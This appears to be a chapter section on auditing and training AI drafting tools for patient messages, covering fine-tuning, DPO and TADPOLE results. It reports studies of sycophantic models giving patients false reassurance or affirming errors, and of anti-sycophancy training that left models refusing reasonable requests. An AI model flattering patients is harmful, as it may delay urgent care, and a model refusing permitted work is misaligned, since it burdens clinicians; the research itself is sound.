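One company has shown that an operator can check its AI intensively, at least for a short time. Included Health reports that physicians, nurses and a pharmacist reviewed every clinical conversation its AI assistant had, daily for seven weeks. They judged 96% of the responses clinically accurate. Because they read everything, they could see the 1.7% of high-risk cases in which the guardrail had not been triggered. However, this is the company's account of its own product, and the assistant spoke directly to patients rather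 than drafting messages for clinicians.

A vendor such as Epic knows the prompt, the model version and the date of each change, and could compare many hospitals, so it would be best placed to notice if false reassurance rose after an update. But it can't call patients or ask why a nurse kept a sentence, and it has a commercial interest in good results.

An outside body would be more independent but would have no data unless hospitals and vendors provided it. Patients' privacy complicates sharing that data, because checking a comforting sentence requires the chart as well as the message. If a patient went to another hospital's emergency department, the patient's usual hospital, the vendor and the outside body might all be unaware of the visit without records from the other hospital or the patient's insurer.

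Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026), in *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, call for testing on a hospital's own patients before launch and repeated audits afterward. They also recommend monitoring edit rates and automation bias, and checking whether errors are concentrated in groups defined by, for example, language, age or condition. They note that hospitals differ greatly in their capacity to do this and recommend shared methods and investment in local staff.

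The hospital, the vendor and outside clinicians could also divide the work. The hospital could draw the sample and prepare the charts, the vendor could supply the prompts and model versions, and the outside clinicians could grade the messages without knowing which began as AI drafts. An outside body could also send every hospital the same test messages, some with falsely reassuring drafts, and publish how many of those drafts each hospital's software and staff caught.

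## Training models to comfort without misleading

When an audit finds false reassurance, developers can try to prevent it by changing the model's instructions, showing it past replies, training it to imitate clinicians, or training it on pairs of better and worse replies. Seegmiller and colleagues tried all four methods at Dartmouth. They counted kinds of sentences, including questions and warnings, in the replies each method produced. They did not check whether the comfort was true, so their results don't show how often each method prevents false reassurance.

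### Prompts, past replies and imitation

The easiest method is to rewrite the prompt. In its themed prompt, Dartmouth told the model that good replies are "typically concise" and may contain some of the eight themes, such as symptom questions or a backup plan. The prompt included a short explanation of each theme.

For each new message, the software retrieved the five most similar cases from the 144,000 training conversations, based on both the messages and the chart summaries, and added the clinicians' replies to the prompt as examples.

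In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a past message and chart summary, then predicts the clinician's reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training changes the model itself to make each token the clinician actually wrote more probable. Dartmouth made one pass through all 144,000 exchanges.

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models further on preference pairs, using a method they call TADPOLE. The table gives the percentage of drafts containing each kind of sentence, averaged over the three small models and all three sets of messages.

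| Theme | Unadapted | Themed prompt | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 94 | 95 | 77 | 97 | 99 |
| Symptom questions | 2 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 29 |
| Medication questions | 5 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Medical assessment | 89 | 94 | 79 | 23 | 28 |
| Medical planning | 82 | 79 | 65 | 26 | 31 |
| Logistics | 59 | 64 | 56 | 38 | 36 |
| Care coordination | 78 | 82 | 69 | 69 | 83 |
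| Safety-net advice | 18 | 18 | 11 | 2 | 25 |

The themed prompt produced many more questions and slightly more assessments, but no more safety-net advice. At least 68% of its drafts still explained a symptom or result without asking about symptoms. Retrieval made drafts less sympathetic and less cautious. Fine-tuning kept the sympathy but nearly eliminated safety-net advice. It also cut the share of drafts with assessments from 89% to 23%, so there were far fewer chances to offer a mistaken explanation.

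### Why imitation loses the caution

Fine-tuned models learn what clinicians usually write. The replies that Dartmouth's clinicians sent usually contained sympathy but rarely a symptom question or safety-net advice, so a model that leaves out "Have you fainted?" matches nearly all of its training examples. If the model also favors the most likely wording, it would express sympathy even more often than the clinicians did and include symptom questions and safety-net advice even less often, which would fit the results.

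Written replies also omit what clinicians did elsewhere. A nurse who reads about dizziness may write "I'm sorry, I'll call you this afternoon" and then ask about fainting during the call. The model can copy that sentence, but it can't reproduce the phone conversation that followed. The training data also excluded messages that never received a written answer. Some of those may have worried a nurse enough to phone at once.

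A fine-tuned model might therefore tell the dizzy woman, "I'm sorry you're feeling dizzy. I'll let the doctor know and we'll be in touch." This invented draft contains no false prognosis, but if she has fainted, it gives her a reason to wait. Someone at the clinic would also have to tell the doctor and contact her, as promised. Care coordination, which includes promises of future contact, appeared in 69% of fine-tuned drafts and 83% of TADPOLE's, compared with 45% of clinicians' replies.

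### Direct preference optimization

Imitation trains a model on good examples but not bad ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies to the same message, one preferred and one rejected, without needing a separate reward model.

The method comes from rearranging the formula for π\*, the ideal trained model, to find the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log[π\*(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

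Z(x) again cancels out when one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. *Direct Preference Optimization* puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to make the graders' choices as probable as possible. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is:

Loss = −log σ(β × log[π(y⁺ | x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β × log[π(y⁻ | x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻ | x)])

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities under π_ref. Training averages this loss over all the pairs. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order produce larger updates.

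At the start, the two copies are identical, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. With β at 0.01, the value Dartmouth used, it falls only to 0.686, so training continues to push the two probabilities apart.

The loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO) has no term for truth. If graders prefer "You did the right thing by listening to your body", DPO trains the model to write it, even when it is false.

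### How TADPOLE makes its pairs

TADPOLE uses a model instead of graders to produce its pairs. The fine-tuned model first writes ordinary replies to 8,000 training messages. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, then rewrites each reply twice for a given theme. The "enhanced" version adds material on that theme, and the "corrupted" version removes it. Each theme has 1,000 of each version.

For safety-net advice, an ordinary reply to the dizzy woman might end, "Let us know if it gets worse." The enhanced version might add, "If you faint, call an ambulance," and the corrupted version would omit both sentences. These examples are invented but follow the procedure.

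The researchers tried several pairings. Training the model to prefer the enhanced reply to the ordinary one worked worst, with an edit-F1 score of 0.10 on messages that nurses had answered with unlimited time. Training it to prefer the enhanced reply to the corrupted one scored 0.14, as did a mixture of all the pairings. The results in the table come from training on the enhanced and corrupted pairs.

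TADPOLE scored 0.20 on the partly synthetic messages, compared with 0.16 for unadapted models and 0.18 for both retrieval and fine-tuning. Qwen3, a small model trained to prefer ordinary replies to corrupted ones, reached 0.25, nearly matching Gemini's 0.26. That matters to hospitals that want to keep patients' data on their own computers, since each training run used a single graphics processor. On the replies clinicians really sent, however, TADPOLE scored 0.14 and plain fine-tuning 0.15. A model's replies will resemble clinicians' replies less if it asks more questions than busy clinicians do.

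The rise in questions and warnings is encouraging, but TADPOLE trains models to include certain themes, and the evaluation counts those same themes. "Have you had a fever?" would count as a symptom question even if the model needed to ask the dizzy woman about fainting. The training pairs also treat more empathy as better whether or not it is warranted, and none was designed to penalize unjustified comfort.

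### Teaching models to disagree

Some methods target sycophancy directly. In the experiment with letters about brand-name and generic drugs, Chen and colleagues tested prompts that gave the models permission to refuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4 had each complied with all 50 illogical requests, but with this permission they rejected 31 and 32, respectively. When the prompt also told them to recall the facts about the drugs first, each model rejected 47 and explained that the two names meant the same medicine.

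The combined prompt worked less well for smaller models. GPT-4o-mini rejected 31 of the 50 requests. Llama3-8B began refusing 33 without giving the correct reason, which would not help a clinician who had typed the wrong name. The developer also has to know which fact matters to write the reminder, and a hospital can't write one in advance for every mistaken belief a patient might have.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals. On cancer drugs that were not in the training set, GPT-4o-mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason 79% of the time. Llama3-8B's rate rose from 30% to 99%, with the correct reason in 70% of cases. The improvement carried over to false claims about singers, writers and places, and scores on general and medical knowledge tests barely changed.

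The drawback was that the models refused some reasonable requests. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20, and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. It would be a poor balance for a drafting tool, because each refill question the model refused would create work for the clinic. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but training only on requests that deserve refusal could plausibly teach a model to refuse too much.

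Supplying the right answer also has uneven effects. In tests by Ping and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B's rate of endorsing false claims made at the start fell from 1.60% to 0.02% when the instructions included the verified answer. Mistral-Small's rate fell from 5.60% to only 3.13%.

General medical training helps too. Manoranjan and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a version trained on medical material. When a patient insisted on a similar but incorrect diagnosis, Gemma changed its leading diagnosis in 79.2% of conversations and MedGemma in 48.3%. MedGemma still accepted an invented disease in about a quarter of conversations. Model size helped less. The larger Llama model changed its diagnosis less often than the smaller one but lost about as much accuracy when it did.

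DPO has had larger effects in a narrower setting. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) worked with models that act as Chinese-language therapists for autistic children. The therapy requires neutral feedback after a wrong answer, because praise could teach the child the mistake. A sycophantic model affirms the error or follows the child off the subject.

The researchers trained models on 912 pairs of replies. GPT-4.1 rewrote one reply in each pair so that the two differed as little as possible. A human expert then judged replies from three models on 182 test cases. On average, the original models avoided sycophancy in 33% of their replies, compared with 61% after fine-tuning on therapy dialogues and 83% after adding direct preference optimization (DPO).

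Ordinary DPO also made the writing worse. With the Qwen model, average length rose from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, and the rate of repeated phrases from about 1% to 4%. Lai and colleagues traced this to changes in wording that the preferred and rejected replies shared. Their modified version gives double weight to the differing words in the rejected reply and half weight to the shared words. It avoided sycophancy in 91% of replies on average, without the extra length or repetition.

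The test cases came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the gains may be smaller on other cases. On a separate test of accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones, the modified method scored 73% and ordinary DPO 71%. Clinicians also rated the Qwen model's conversations on eight qualities, but not on warmth, so the study can't show whether the model became colder.

### Whether warmth and accuracy can rise together

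Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training made models less accurate. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of this loss comes from the training conversations. They trained three small models on three versions of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, one with the original answers, one with warm rewrites, and one with an "adaptive" tone that depended on the subject.

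The models trained on the original answers often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more. On medical exam questions, the warm and original-tone versions scored within one percentage point of each other in every model family. This conflicts with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose cold models mostly kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and kept the original wording of the neutral answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' cold answers were rewritten. Either difference might explain the conflict. The new result weakens the claim that warmth alone reduces accuracy, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless.

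Changing the training material helped more than changing the tone. Shi and colleagues made a smaller set of 4,803 examples resembling their test tasks. In the adaptive version, answers were direct for mathematics, firm when the user might be wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on the warm version raised its counseling empathy score from 3.47 to 3.61 and its medical reasoning accuracy from 43% to 47%, while its exam score stayed at 59%. But its score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 50% to 27%. The adaptive version also raised empathy and medical reasoning, and it lowered honesty less, to 42%, but the exam score dropped to 55%. Both versions lowered Qwen3-8B's empathy and medical reasoning scores.

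Adaptive tone can also make a model colder. On the larger set of conversations, it lowered the counseling score in all three model families, by 0.79 points for Qwen, while warm rewriting raised the score in all three. Adaptive tone left most sycophancy in place. On a forced-choice test of agreement with users, the best result for Llama was an increase in non-sycophantic answers from 3.7% to 9.6%.

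A blanket instruction to be warm can make a model less accurate. In Shi and colleagues' prompting tests, it cut Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 22%. Adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to medical questions also lowered the original Llama's accuracy, from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes sent the user to crisis support instead of answering. After training on the warm task-specific set, the model's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49% when these sentences were added.

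Shi and colleagues also trained one model with a reward for empathy. Empathy rose, while honesty and factual recall fell. They left testing a reward that scores empathy and correctness together for future work.

If a developer adds the warmth and accuracy scores, a misleading draft can beat a safe one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warm but falsely reassuring draft scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.5 for accuracy, while a plainer, safe draft scores 0.5 and 0.8. The misleading draft wins, 1.4 to 1.3. If any unsupported reassurance instead reduced the total to zero, the safe draft would win, and warmth would count only when comparing safe drafts. This rule would work only if the grader could recognize unsupported reassurance.

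### A preference pair for the dizzy patient

A preference pair for the dizzy woman could use the original draft as the rejected reply:

> I'm so sorry you're feeling this way. This is very common and usually settles. You were right to listen to your body. The doctor is keeping a close eye on you.

The preferred reply might read:

> I'm sorry you've been dizzy since the dose went up. That must be worrying. Have you fainted, nearly fainted or fallen? Have you had chest pain, trouble breathing or a racing heartbeat since you stopped the pill? Stopping this medicine suddenly can cause problems, so please phone the clinic today and we will decide with you whether to restart it, and at what dose. If you faint, have chest pain or struggle to breathe, call an ambulance instead.

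The preferred reply is at least as warm as the draft. It acknowledges her worry, asks about fainting, and neither praises nor scolds her for stopping the pill. A clinician would still have to adapt the wording to her. The reply follows an order similar to that of one Dartmouth clinician's answer to the patient who complained of weakness.

The preferred reply is also more than twice as long, so a model might learn only to write longer replies. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about medical images. When developers used reference answers as the preferred responses, the models copied the answers' length without becoming more accurate. If a hospital trained a model to prefer clinicians' real replies over AI drafts, the model could likewise learn to be brief.

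A second pair could isolate the medical point by matching the preferred reply with a copy that replaces the warning about stopping suddenly with "You did the right thing by listening to your body". Lai and colleagues found that such small edits improved every method they compared, by one to four percentage points.

The training set also needs cases where reassurance is right. If a nurse had examined the woman that morning, ruled out fainting and found a normal pulse and blood pressure, the better reply could explain this and tell her the dizziness should ease. Without such pairs, the model might learn never to reassure anyone, much as the models trained only on refusals turned down reasonable requests.

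### What graders need to know

Someone who sees only the two replies might choose the shorter, more soothing one. To prefer the other for the right reasons, a grader must know that stopping a beta-blocker abruptly can be dangerous and that a patient may have fainted even if her message doesn't mention it. The grader also needs the patient's chart to see why she takes the drug, whether she has heart disease and what else she takes. The grader must also know whether anyone has arranged follow-up and whether the clinic can take her call today.

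Patients usually lack this information, and the woman may be pleased to hear that she was right. Training on such ratings can teach a model to agree with her. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts also favors agreement, even without further training.

Clinicians' edits seem to be a better source, because hospitals already store them and clinicians can open the chart. But clinicians may not have read the sentences they left unedited. A system that treated a lack of edits as approval would count the bad drafts that MedStar's physicians sent unchanged as good examples. If a physician edited a draft but missed the error, and the edited version became the preferred reply, both the preferred and rejected replies would contain the error, so DPO would do little to remove it.

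Edits also differ in quality. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) contrasts two clinicians who override an AI's drug recommendation: an inexperienced nurse practitioner who is unfamiliar with the drug, and an experienced internist whose patient's potassium is too high. The overrides look the same in a log, but only the internist's gives the model information about the patient. Deletions from draft replies are ambiguous in the same way.

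Edits could still help a hospital find drafts worth grading. Clinicians could then consult the chart, write the preferred replies, and record what made the other version unsafe. Dartmouth paid its clinicians $50 for every ten replies, which it expected to take an hour. At that rate, 1,000 preferred replies would take 100 hours and cost $5,000, excluding review by a second clinician. Lai and colleagues used slightly fewer than 1,000 pairs.
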